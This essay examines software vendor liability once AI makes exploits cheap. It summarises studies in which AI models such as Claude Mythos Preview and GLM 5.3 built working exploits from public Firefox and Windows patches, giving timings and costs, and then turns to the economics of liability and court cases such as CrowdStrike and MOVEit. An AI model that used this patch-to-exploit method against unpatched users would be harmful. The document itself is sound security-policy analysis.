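# Liability for insecure software when AI makes exploits cheap and fast

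## What cheap exploits change for software makers and users

Software liability law decides who pays when attackers break into a program and do harm through it. The attackers are often beyond a court's reach, so the loss tends to stay with the customer unless the law shifts part of it to the vendor that supplied the software. Supporters of this shift argue that vendors who don't bear the loss can spend less on security and undercut more careful rivals. The European Union has gone furthest. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold there, and its new Product Liability Directive extends the rules on defective products to software. In the United States, the main ideas are still proposals. The argument for vendor liability predates the current generation of AI, but AI now makes it possible to turn a published security fix into a working attack within hours,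 for a few thousand dollars or less.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security, and an exploit is the working code or method that uses the flaw to do harm. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Once the vendor has disclosed and fixed it, it becomes an N-day, which attackers can still exploit on any system that has not installed the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it.

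Under negligence law, a vendor pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so the customer has to show what the vendor should have done differently. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the product causes, even if the maker was careful. A vendor that tested thoroughly and still shipped a dangerous flaw would normally escape a negligence claim, but it might owe damages under strict liability if a court judged the product defective.

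### From fix to exploit

When a vendor publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed, and work out the flaw. Vendors could tolerate this because working out the flaw was slow and took rare skill. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the delay. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious 2023 flaw, took about two weeks. Of 25 N-days (publicly known flaws) that the security firm Mandiant examined in 2020, 16 had taken attackers a month or more to exploit.

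Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study in June 2026 that measured how much of that delay is left. They took 18 security fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. For each fix, they gave six Claude models the public code change and test builds from before and after it. The models had no internet access and could not see the private bug notes kept by Mozilla, Firefox's maker. An exploit counted only if it read a secret file that the software should have kept out of reach and failed on the repaired build. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The next best model produced two.

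Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so a fix appears in its public code before it reaches users' browsers. For the first flaw the model exploited, the fix appeared 18 days before Mozilla released the repaired version of Firefox. An attacker with the same model would have had a working exploit for nearly all of that time.

Windows was a harder test, because Microsoft does not publish its source code and the models had to work from compiled files. Xiao and colleagues used 21 flaws from January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Mythos Preview could trigger 18 of them on demand within six hours, for about $2,200. It then built eight full exploits for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and no other model built any. It triggered 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Administrators use such ratings,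 which assume a human attacker, to decide what to patch first.

These results are narrower than the counts suggest. The Firefox tests ran against a standalone build of one component, and an attacker would have to get past further defences in the real browser. Every Windows flaw was local, meaning it gives full control only to somebody who already runs code on the machine. An attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards on its public models for the tests. It sells the models it was measuring, though an attempt had to pass automatic checks to count as a success.

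In a second study, a model attacked the complete browser, which removed the most important of these limits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises this work, which the research institute Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026. The researchers gave GLM 5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model produced a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited it. The computing cost was about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 of the allowed 48 hours.

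The $1,000 is the price of one more attack once everything else is in place. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, including a realistic test environment and earlier trials. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The study therefore partly measured the finding of a zero-day, which a vendor could not have prevented by shipping fixes faster. The attacks on Google's Chrome failed, at a cost of around another $100,000, but Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

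GLM 5.3 matters more for the terms of its release than for its skill. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to secure their own systems, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a customer or shut the model down. Z.ai published GLM 5.3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download, modify and run it, and no provider can withdraw the copies people already have. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, adds that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards. Ament and colleagues met no refusals from any provider they used.

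Keeping the best models closed therefore gives vendors some time, and estimates of how much are fairly close. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running index of research, puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind.

### Who can close the gap

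Vendors control the part of the patch gap before a fix ships, and customers control the part after. The six Firefox attacks fell in the first part, which only Mozilla could have shortened. Mozilla is one of the quicker vendors. Firefox updates itself, and Mozilla has moved its small releases from monthly to weekly. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes Mozilla's practice of keeping detailed bug reports private for months after a fix. That precaution protects users less than it did, because a model can now build an exploit from the code change alone.

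After a fix is released, most of the delay is on the customer's side. The best public measure comes from the yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, the US telecommunications company. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), down from 38% the year before. KEV is a public list, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, of flaws that attackers have used, so these are the strongest candidates for fixing first. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to CyberScoop, which quotes the full report, the sample was more than 13,000 organisations and the count starts when an organisation detects the flaw. Meanwhile, exploited vulnerabilities had become the most common way into a victim's systems, at 31% of breaches.

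A growing workload explains this better than laziness does. Sistany's *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) shows that the number of KEV repairs waiting on these organisations grew by 78% in a year. The data come from the security company Qualys and include more than a billion repair records, according to Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Teams closed the items they got to about as fast as before, but they got to a smaller share of them. Even well-run organisations left 60% to 70% of KEV flaws open after a week. Staff also have to test patches to avoid crashes, and many fixes require downtime, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

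AI can hardly have caused the slowdown, because Verizon's data stop in November 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The data show how customers patched when exploits were still expected to take weeks. Large, centrally managed fleets patch much faster, but still take longer than the hours a model needs to write an exploit. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for automatic updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11.

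The vendor also has some influence over how long customers take to install a fix. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, cites a measurement of 8.4 million vulnerable machines. Half of the machines had the fix after 27 days where updates installed silently, compared with 41 days where users had to act. That two-week difference is worthwhile, and it comes from a choice the vendor makes when designing the product.

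### Have attackers sped up?

A model's ability to write an exploit in an hour does not show that criminals now attack sooner. Published figures on how soon attacks come look contradictory, largely because they measure the time between different events. Google, which owns Mandiant, counts from the day a patch becomes available to the first attack. Its latest result is in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), and results for earlier years appear in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Lbath and colleagues count from a flaw's CVE record, its numbered entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, until CISA adds the flaw to KEV. The security firm VulnCheck gives a share of flaws instead of a duration, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. The Zero Day Clock, a website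 described in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, uses 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's mean, from Google Cloud and Help Net Security | Patch available | First exploitation | 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, an estimated −7 in 2025 |
| Median from Lbath and colleagues | CVE record published | Flaw listed in KEV | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
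| VulnCheck's share, from Infosecurity Magazine | CVE record published | First evidence of attack | Attacks on or before the starting day: up from 24% to almost 30% |
| Zero Day Clock's median, from Resilient Cyber | Flaw disclosed | First observed exploit | 771 days in 2018, 84 in 2021, 6 in 2023, 4 hours in 2024 |

The average can be minus seven days only if many attacks in the sample began before a patch existed. Those attacks used zero-days, which customers could not yet patch, so the average is poor evidence of how quickly attackers exploit published fixes. Most of the fall in Google's series also came early, with the average already down to five days in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software.

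The Zero Day Clock's figures depend heavily on the choice of average. Tom's Hardware reports its mean for 2021 as nearly a year and its median as 84 days, about a fourfold difference. Grouping flaws by year of disclosure also makes recent times to exploit look shorter, even if attackers have not changed their pace, because a flaw disclosed this spring cannot yet have waited two years for its first exploit.

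Lbath and colleagues found no acceleration. Besides the flat median, 24% to 30% of each year's KEV entries appeared on or before the day of their CVE record, with no trend, and VulnCheck's two figures fall within that range. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record in 2026, compared with one or two days in 2020 to 2025. They suggest that defenders have kept up or that attackers do not yet use these AI systems at scale, and say they cannot distinguish between the two explanations using the records. The data may also end too early to show an effect, since their KEV series stops with records published in mid-July and Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August. For now, the case that AI shortens the patch gap's safe period rests on demonstrations, and any rule based on it would be written before statistics on harm support it.

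### Software that was not worth attacking

Firefox and Windows have large security teams, but most software does not. Sistany recounts the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's argument that few people could find and exploit flaws, and they looked for ones that would sell for a good price. Other code was safe mainly because it was not worth their time. Sistany calls this unplanned protection a subsidy from the scarcity of expert hours, and automation removes it.

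Suppose an attacker expects to extort $10,000 from a few hundred dental practices that use the same booking program. The attack loses money if a specialist needs several weeks to write the exploit, but it is profitable if the exploit costs $2,000. The dental practices and the $10,000 are invented, but the $2,000 is Anthropic's average for the Windows kernel, which is presumably a harder target than a booking program.

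No one has yet run the equivalent of the Firefox tests on software like this, so the argument is an inference, though there is some evidence that expertise is no longer the bottleneck. Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. First-time finders received 70% of discovery credits, up from 51% after their share had fallen every year since 2022. The count covers people who report flaws, not criminals, but the skills are much the same. Easier discovery also helps vendors, who can search their own code before release, but it does little for a product whose vendor no longer looks for flaws.

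Cheap exploits most endanger products that are slow or difficult to patch. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household and office equipment, which may have fixed maintenance windows or firmware that only the vendor can change. These products often contain the same open-source components as better-maintained ones. When a component's maintainers publish a fix, they also reveal the flaw in every product that includes it, and owners of devices that the vendor no longer supports have no update to install.

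Formal security certificates also rely on the old assumption that exploits are expensive. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products, evaluators may pass a product with known, unfixed flaws if exploiting them would take a more capable attacker than the certificate covers. They score that capability partly by the time and expertise an attack requires, and a cheap AI model reduces both. Sistany observes that certificates come up for review when a product changes or a certificate expires, not when attacks become easier. A law that accepted such a certificate as proof of care would therefore be relying on how hard attacks were when the evaluators signed it.

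## Checking whether carelessness pays

Cheaper attacks should push even the vendor of a little-known program to spend more on security, but whether they do depends on who pays for the damage.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecure systems at least as much on bad incentives as on bad technology. His first example was cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless until epidemics of fraud ended their complacency. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

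Software vendors are in much the same position as those European banks. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) notes that buyers typically waive claims for harm when they accept the purchase terms, so a vendor usually risks no more than the price of the contract. It cites CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024. Legal experts mostly thought CrowdStrike's terms protected it from paying customers more than they had paid for the product. A vendor pays to write its patches, but customers bear the cost of installing them.

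Some of the harm from insecure software falls on people who never bought it. In an example Anderson borrows from the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner might spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect the machine, but hardly $1 to stop attackers using the machine against Amazon. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and Anderson and Moore compare this one to air pollution.

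Careful vendors also reach the market later. A program is worth more when many people use it, its first copy may cost millions and later copies almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, so arriving early is a big advantage. Anderson describes the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considers it perfectly rational. Strict security can also drive away the outside developers whose applications attract users.

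### What buyers cannot see

This would matter less if buyers could recognise secure software and pay more for it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explains what happens when they can't. In his model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot see quality, and at a price *p* only owners of cars worth *p* or less will sell. The average car for sale therefore has quality *p*/2, which a buyer values at 0.75*p*. Because that is always less than the price, no car sells.

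Anderson applies a milder version of the used-car argument, in which the bad cars sell and the good ones disappear, to security products. Buyers who can't tell two products apart won't pay extra for the one that cost more to secure, so its vendor must either cut that spending or lose money. Software differs from used cars because a vendor doesn't know all the flaws in its own product, but it does know how hard it looked for them, which is enough for the argument to hold. ITPro's *A robust cyber security industry requires software vendors to pull their weight* quotes a White House report with the same diagnosis, that customers don't demand better software because they don't know how to measure it.

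Under the Common Criteria certification scheme, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator, so certification may help less than it should. Anderson expected vendors to shop around for the most lenient evaluator. He had worked on half a dozen disputed cases, and none left him satisfied with the scheme.

Independent researchers are another source of information, and a vendor can make their work harder by hiding how its product works or threatening to sue. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models the effect. Hackers in the model choose which systems to examine, closed systems cost more to examine than open ones, and criminals generally gain more from a flaw than researchers who report it. The extra cost therefore deters researchers more than criminals, and attackers are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system. The main result is a proof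 about rational players, not a measurement, and it assumes that at least some honest researchers can examine open systems at no cost.

### Two vendors and one attack

In an invented example, two vendors sell rival products, and the careful one spends €2m a year more on security. A mass attack on either product would cause €50m of harm. Before exploits become cheap, the yearly chance of such an attack is 2% for the careless vendor and 1% for the careful one, so expected harm is €1m and €0.5m a year respectively. Care therefore costs €2m to avoid €0.5m of expected harm, and at those odds the careless vendor's choice is better for society as a whole.

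Once exploits are cheap, the chance of harm is 20% for the careless vendor and 5% for the careful one, so expected harm is now €10m a year and €2.5m a year respectively. Care prevents €7.5m of harm a year and still costs €2m, a net gain to society of €5.5m. But a vendor that bears none of the harm still saves €2m by skipping that care, and it can use the saving to undercut its rival.

Suppose the vendor bears a share *s* of the harm. A careless vendor then expects to pay €10*s* million a year, and a careful one €2 million plus €2.5*s* million. Care is cheaper when *s* exceeds the yearly cost of care divided by the yearly harm that care avoids, which is 2 ÷ 7.5, or about 27%. Under the old odds that threshold was 2 ÷ 0.5, or 400%, so even a vendor that paid for all the harm would have had no reason to spend more.

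If victims recover everything the law allows, the two main liability rules give the following yearly costs, counting both care and expected damages.

| Rule | Careful vendor pays | Careless vendor pays | Harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | €2m | nothing | €2.5m if the vendor is careful, €10m if careless |
| Strict liability | €4.5m | €10m | none |
| Negligence | €2m | €10m | €2.5m if the vendor is careful, none if careless |

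Under both rules, the careless vendor ends up worse off than the careful one, provided it has the money to pay. The careful vendor's lead is €8m under negligence and €5.5m under strict liability. Under negligence, the careful vendor also comes out ahead when victims recover a smaller share of their losses, *s*. The careless vendor expects to pay €10m × *s* and the careful one only €2m, so *s* must exceed 20%, compared with 27% under strict liability. These advantages depend on courts telling the two vendors apart, and so on how the law defines reasonable care. If courts failed to recognise carelessness in more than a quarter of cases, the threshold under negligence would rise above the 27% for strict liability.

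Under strict liability, prices also reflect the harm that software causes. The careless vendor has to recover €10m a year from its customers and the careful one €4.5m, so even a buyer who knows nothing about security can compare their prices. Under negligence, the careful vendor's price leaves out the €2.5m of harm that its users still face. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) count this signal as a benefit where consumers misjudge risks, but weigh it against the cost of litigation. In the studies they cite, victims and defendants together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for each dollar that victims of product accidents receive. At that rate, the careful vendor's €2.5m in damages would bring at least another €2.5m in legal expenses, and society's yearly gain would shrink from €5.5m to €3m or less. A negligence rule that worked perfectly would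 avoid most of these expenses, because nobody would have a reason to sue the careful vendor.

The assumption most worth doubting is that care will keep preventing attacks. Care pays because it lowers the chance of an attack by 15 percentage points. If AI raised that chance to 20% for the careless vendor and 19% for the careful one, care would again avoid only €0.5m, and liability would transfer money without improving security. There is some reason to worry about this, because Epoch AI's attack succeeded against six Firefox versions in a row, and Mozilla is not a careless vendor.

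Anderson gave an older reason for the same worry. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which turns up about once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds a bug that a defender with 10 million hours has probably missed. The defender would need roughly a billion hours to have a good chance of catching it, which was out of reach when people did the testing.

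### When care gets cheaper too

Machine hours cost much less, and defenders can buy them too. Firefox is the best-documented case. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* (2026). Mozilla's own monthly chart is consistent with that total, showing 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026.

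Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, all fixed in a single release. Outside reporters supplied 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with the same model, a third with other models, and a third with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. AI therefore found about four in five of the bugs. Two of the bugs Mozilla made public were 15 and 20 years old, in code that people had been testing heavily for years.

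The count overstates the gain in safety. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but it bases these ratings on the type of crash and does not usually check whether an attacker could exploit the bug. The bugs found in April were also partly a backlog, since the model was searching old code for the first time.

Finding bugs got cheaper much faster than fixing them did. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and its engineers had to remove duplicates, rank the findings, review the patches and manage the releases. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) expects this to be the general pattern. A model can report a suspected defect cheaply, but maintainers still have to confirm it, decide how urgent it is and release a fix. Mozilla built its system on its existing testing infrastructure, and says that the pipeline around the model has to suit each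 project. A vendor with three developers could run the same model but be unable to deal with the results.

If AI nevertheless halves the cost of care in the example to €1m a year, the threshold falls to 13% (1 ÷ 7.5). The careful vendor then pays €3.5m under strict liability and €1m under negligence. Without liability, the careless vendor is still better off, but only by €1m. The cost of care might also rise, since a vendor that can find ten times as many bugs may have to fix ten times as many. If it rises to €3m, the threshold increases to 40%.

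### When making the vendor pay backfires

The example keeps the number of customers fixed, but a vendor can respond to liability by changing that number. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) includes this response in an economic model of a vendor, its users and a government. Many users skip patching because it is costly, which raises the risk for everyone else on the network, since infected machines spread the attack.

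August and Tunca compare three policies. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users for some or all of their losses from zero-day attacks. Patch liability makes it cover part or all of their patching costs, and a government standard sets a minimum level of security for the vendor to meet during development. In the short run the product's security is fixed. In the long run the vendor can invest to make flaws less likely, with these results:

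| Policy in the long run | Zero-day attacks rare | Zero-day attacks common |
|---|---|---|
| Loss liability | Can raise both investment and social welfare | Ineffective |
| Patch liability | Paying the full cost can be best | Paying part helps if patching is cheap, fails if it is expensive |
| Security standard | Can beat both forms of liability if attacks are rare enough | Weaker than partial patch liability, unless patching is expensive |

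Loss liability goes wrong because each extra customer is another possible claim. The vendor raises its price to reduce usage, and people who would have benefited from the software go without it. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a short summary of the same line of work, advises governments against loss liability where users' risks are connected, because welfare mostly falls even when the vendor invests more. The journal article is more favorable to loss liability where zero-days are rare. The summary suggests implementing patch liability as a discount for customers who agree to patch properly.

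Which column applies today depends on what counts as a zero-day. The security blog flyingpenguin quotes the definition that August and Tunca took from a 2005 press article, which covers attacks "either prior to, or within hours of, a public announcement" of a flaw. This is broader than the usual meaning because it includes attacks using an exploit that a model writes a few hours after the patch comes out. If criminals start to write exploits as quickly as in the demonstrations, many N-day attacks will move into the right-hand column, where liability for losses performs worst.

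flyingpenguin's main complaint is that the model treats investment in security as little more than patching. That isn't quite fair, because in the long run the vendor can reduce flaws during development. But the blog also compares software to a dam, which engineers can design to withstand floods nobody has seen before, and good software design has a similar effect. Mozilla's logs recorded many attempts by its models to break out of the browser's protective sandbox by a known route, and all of them failed because engineers had earlier closed off the whole route instead of fixing each bug. Investment of this kind lowers the harm from flaws that nobody has found yet.

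A more serious limit here is that the model has only one vendor. No careless rival can undercut that vendor, so the model cannot show the main benefit that supporters of liability claim. It does show a drawback to weigh against that benefit.

Lam (2016), in *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, finds a separate problem with holding vendors fully liable. In the model, a vendor can spend money on preventing attacks before release or on finding and fixing bugs afterwards. Under full liability, it spends too little on prevention and too much on later fixes, because it ignores users' cost of installing them. Being able to fix the product later also makes the vendor more willing to release a weak version. Lam leaves prices out, so this result doesn't depend on the vendor driving customers away.

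AI may make Lam's distortion worse, because it has cut the cost of finding bugs after release. Lam's remedy combines a minimum standard for prevention, which a regulator can check by testing for known flaws, with liability for only part of the harm. In *Information Security and Externalities*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier also argues that the vendor should not carry all of the liability, because the toolmaker, the attacker and the network's owner contribute too. In the two-vendor example, care pays at any share between 27% and 100%, which leaves plenty of room to divide liability this way.

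### Reputation and large buyers

Vendors already lose customers when their products fail, and some economists think this gives them most of their incentive to make products safe. Polinsky and Shavell argue that liability deserves credit only for the safety it adds beyond what market forces and regulation already produce. They report that liability produced no measurable gain in safety for the several widely sold products that researchers had studied. They conclude that the case for liability is weak where customers and regulators are paying attention.

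The example can also account for reputation. If each mass attack costs the vendor a sum *L* in lost future profit, care reduces the expected loss by 15% of *L*. Care then pays for itself without any liability once *L* reaches about €13m. Under the old odds, *L* would have had to be €200m. Cheap exploits therefore also give vendors a stronger reputational reason to take care, and a large vendor whose customers are quick to leave may need little other incentive. Smaller losses still reduce the liability needed. If an attack costs the vendor €5m in profit, the law has to place only about 17% of the harm on it, instead of 27%.

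Mozilla's April fixes support the objection, since no liability rule prompted them. But a browser is close to the ideal case for reputation to push a vendor to fix flaws. Millions of people use it, outsiders make their living attacking it, and users can switch to a rival in minutes. A dental practice that loses its booking records may never learn which program let the attacker in, and changing the program means moving every patient's file and retraining the staff. Polinsky and Shavell themselves expect liability to be more useful for products that are not widely sold, because fewer people notice when they fail.

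Large buyers can demand evidence before they sign. Biczók and colleagues describe proposals for governments to buy only from suppliers that attest to secure development practices. That could make hidden spending visible, at least where the buyer has enough bargaining power and someone checks the answers. A practice with six dentists can't negotiate such terms. Even when a buyer can, the person choosing the software may have other priorities. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from famous suppliers, since nobody gets fired for it.

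Reputation and procurement do little to protect people who aren't party to the sale. Polinsky and Shavell treat harm to strangers separately, with examples such as fishermen after an oil spill, and find the case for liability stronger there because victims who are not customers cannot punish the firm by buying elsewhere. The patients whose records leak from the booking program are in the same position, since they didn't choose the software and most have never heard of the vendor.

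## Finding out what a hacked customer can recover today

When a dental practice's records leak, the patients usually sue the practice rather than the maker of its booking software. They know the practice and gave it their details, and data-protection laws mostly make whoever collected the data responsible for protecting it. California's privacy statute, for example, lets residents claim roughly $100 to $800 each from a larger business whose poor security let thieves take their data, without having to prove any loss. A hacked organisation is therefore often both a victim and a defendant, and the vendor bears little of the loss beyond what its customer can recover from it.

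Suppose the practice is in the United States and pays $6,000 a year for the program. An attack through a flaw in the program costs the practice $200,000: $120,000 in lost appointments and repairs, and $80,000 in notifying patients and settling their claims. These figures are invented. The practice would have to recover $54,000 under strict liability or $40,000 under negligence to reach the shares at which care was worthwhile in the two-vendor example.

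### What the licence leaves

The practice can first sue for breach of contract, and that claim depends on terms that someone at the front desk probably clicked through. Software licences commonly disclaim implied warranties (promises the law otherwise reads into a sale, such as fitness for ordinary use), exclude lost profits, and cap any remaining liability, often at a year's fees. Under that cap, the practice can recover at most $6,000, or 3% of its loss.

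The customer gets even that only if the vendor broke a promise, and few vendors promise that their code is secure. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) cites a 2008 survey of the case law by the legal scholar Michael Scott, who knew of no reported decision that had clearly held a software vendor in breach of an express warranty.

Courts can set such terms aside only on narrow grounds. They have often applied the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute that US states use for sales of goods, to software licences. Under the Code, a written disclaimer of the main implied warranty must be conspicuous. A judge can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, roughly one that is grossly unfair and that the weaker party had no real chance to reject. If the licence offers only repair and the vendor fails to make the repair, the customer may regain its ordinary remedies. The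 Code presumes that a limit on damages is unfair when a consumer product injures somebody, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses. According to Musser, courts routinely enforce these limits without much scrutiny, even in take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

A claim of gross negligence is a more promising way to get past a liability cap. Many states don't let a party contract out of liability for it, and many commercial agreements exempt it from the cap. But the standard is hard to meet. Georgia's statute, for example, defines gross negligence as failing to take even the care that an inattentive person would.

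### Delta and the untested update

The best-known test of this exception arose from a faulty software update, not a hack. CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights and put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied in August that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. That is less than 2% of Delta's claimed losses, so an airline with its own legal department had much the same protection as the dental practice.

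Delta sued in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, mostly on theories that might escape the cap. It alleged breach of contract, gross negligence, fraud, and computer trespass under a Georgia statute that prohibits using someone's computer without authority. Delta said that it had turned off automatic updates and that CrowdStrike had changed its machines anyway. CrowdStrike answered that Delta was presenting a contract dispute as a tort case.

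Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let most of the case proceed on 16 May 2025, including the gross negligence and trespass claims and a narrower fraud claim about CrowdStrike's promise not to put an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers. Delta had alleged that trying the update on a single computer would have exposed the error, and the judge found this enough to support the gross negligence claim at that stage. Delta still has to prove these claims. If it proves only ordinary carelessness, the cap should hold, but proving gross negligence could raise the damages from millions to hundreds of millions.

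A hacked customer would find this route harder than Delta has. A jury can easily understand the failure to run a basic test, but a vendor that tested its code and missed a subtle flaw took some care, which usually defeats a claim of gross negligence. Musser compares CrowdStrike with Linkos Group, the Ukrainian company whose accounting software Russian hackers used to spread the NotPetya malware in 2017. Each incident caused about $10 billion in losses, but Musser thinks Linkos almost certainly could not have stopped such capable attackers. That is open to dispute, since Ukraine's cyber police said at the time that the company had ignored repeated warnings about its security. A customer would have to argue such points in court, and most of the evidence would be in the vendor's files.

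### Suing for negligence

If the contract yields only $6,000, the practice might try an ordinary negligence claim. It would first have to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care. US tort law imposes a general duty not to injure people through carelessness, but under the economic loss rule there is no general duty to avoid causing them purely financial loss. Software vendors do face claims when their code hurts somebody. Musser's examples are a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a truck that stalled in an intersection because of a computer chip. But the practice's entire $200,000 loss is financial, as is most harm from stolen data or system outages.

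Courts justify the rule differently depending on whether the two sides have a contract. If they do, as with the practice and its vendor, courts want them to rely on the remedies they agreed to. If they don't, as with the patients and the vendor, courts fear that one mistake could create unlimited liability. The rule can therefore block claims by both the customer and the people whose data the customer held.

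The hacker's crime is another obstacle to recovery. In tort cases, courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime unless that party has a special relationship with the victim, such as a landlord's with a tenant. A software vendor can argue that it has no such relationship with its users, let alone with their patients.

These obstacles vary from state to state. In 2014 a federal court in Minnesota, hearing claims over the theft of customer data from the retailer Target, examined the economic loss rule in 11 states and concluded that in six of them it did not, on its face, bar the claims. Florida's highest court has confined the rule to product liability cases. Courts also make an exception for professional malpractice, which Musser would extend to software developers. The practice may not be able to choose the most favourable state's law, because software licences usually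 specify whose law applies. If a court enforces a licence's waiver of tort claims, the vendor owes the customer no duty, whatever the state's version of the rule. The patients can avoid that problem because they signed no licence.

### The MOVEit cases

The largest current test of claims by such strangers involves MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending sensitive files. In late May 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p used a zero-day in it to copy personal data from customers' systems. The security firm Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and over 90 million people. The vendor, Progress Software, learned of the attack on the evening of 28 May.

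A federal panel moved the lawsuits to one judge, Allison Burroughs in Massachusetts, who is using test cases, called bellwethers, to decide shared issues. The plaintiffs are mainly people whose data the thieves took. They sued Progress and organisations that had used MOVEit or hired somebody who did. On 31 July 2025 Burroughs ruled on requests by 15 defendants to dismiss the bellwether complaint. According to *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), by Hagens Berman, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, the claims that survived against every group of defendants included negligence, unfair business practices under Massachusetts and California law, and a claim that the plaintiffs were third-party beneficiaries. A third-party beneficiary claim allows people who never signed a contract to enforce it if the parties meant it to benefit them.

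The two sides describe the outcome differently. Cohen Milstein, whose lawyer Douglas McNamara is one of the plaintiffs' five lead counsel, says the judge "largely denied" the motions. Progress Software (2026) reports in its filing for the quarter to 31 May that the court has dismissed 23 of the 33 bellwether claims "in whole or in part", which leaves ten untouched. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the company's figure includes claims the judge only partly dismissed, as well as further cuts she made in January 2026 after the company asked her to reconsider.

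The case is still far from a trial. The court set 29 September 2026 as the end of fact-finding, and the two sides are due to argue until late that year over whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group (class certification). Progress did not expect the litigation to end before mid-2027, four years after the attack.

Business customers have brought almost none of the claims in this litigation. Progress Software reports one claim against it by a customer and one by an insurer trying to recover costs it paid for a customer. Other customers may have settled privately or gone to arbitration, but the licence terms are probably a large part of the reason so few have sued. An insurer generally inherits its customer's rights along with the limits on them, so it would face the same liability cap.

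So far the attack has cost Progress little. About $1.1 million of its $15 million in cyber insurance was left at the end of May. Its own net cost that quarter was $1.3 million, against revenue of $253 million, and it had set aside nothing for damages because it could not estimate them. Revenue from existing customers, after upgrades and cancellations, held at 99% to 100% of the previous year's. That figure is weak evidence about reputation because it covers all of the company's products and starts well after the attack, but it doesn't suggest that buyers are still punishing the company.

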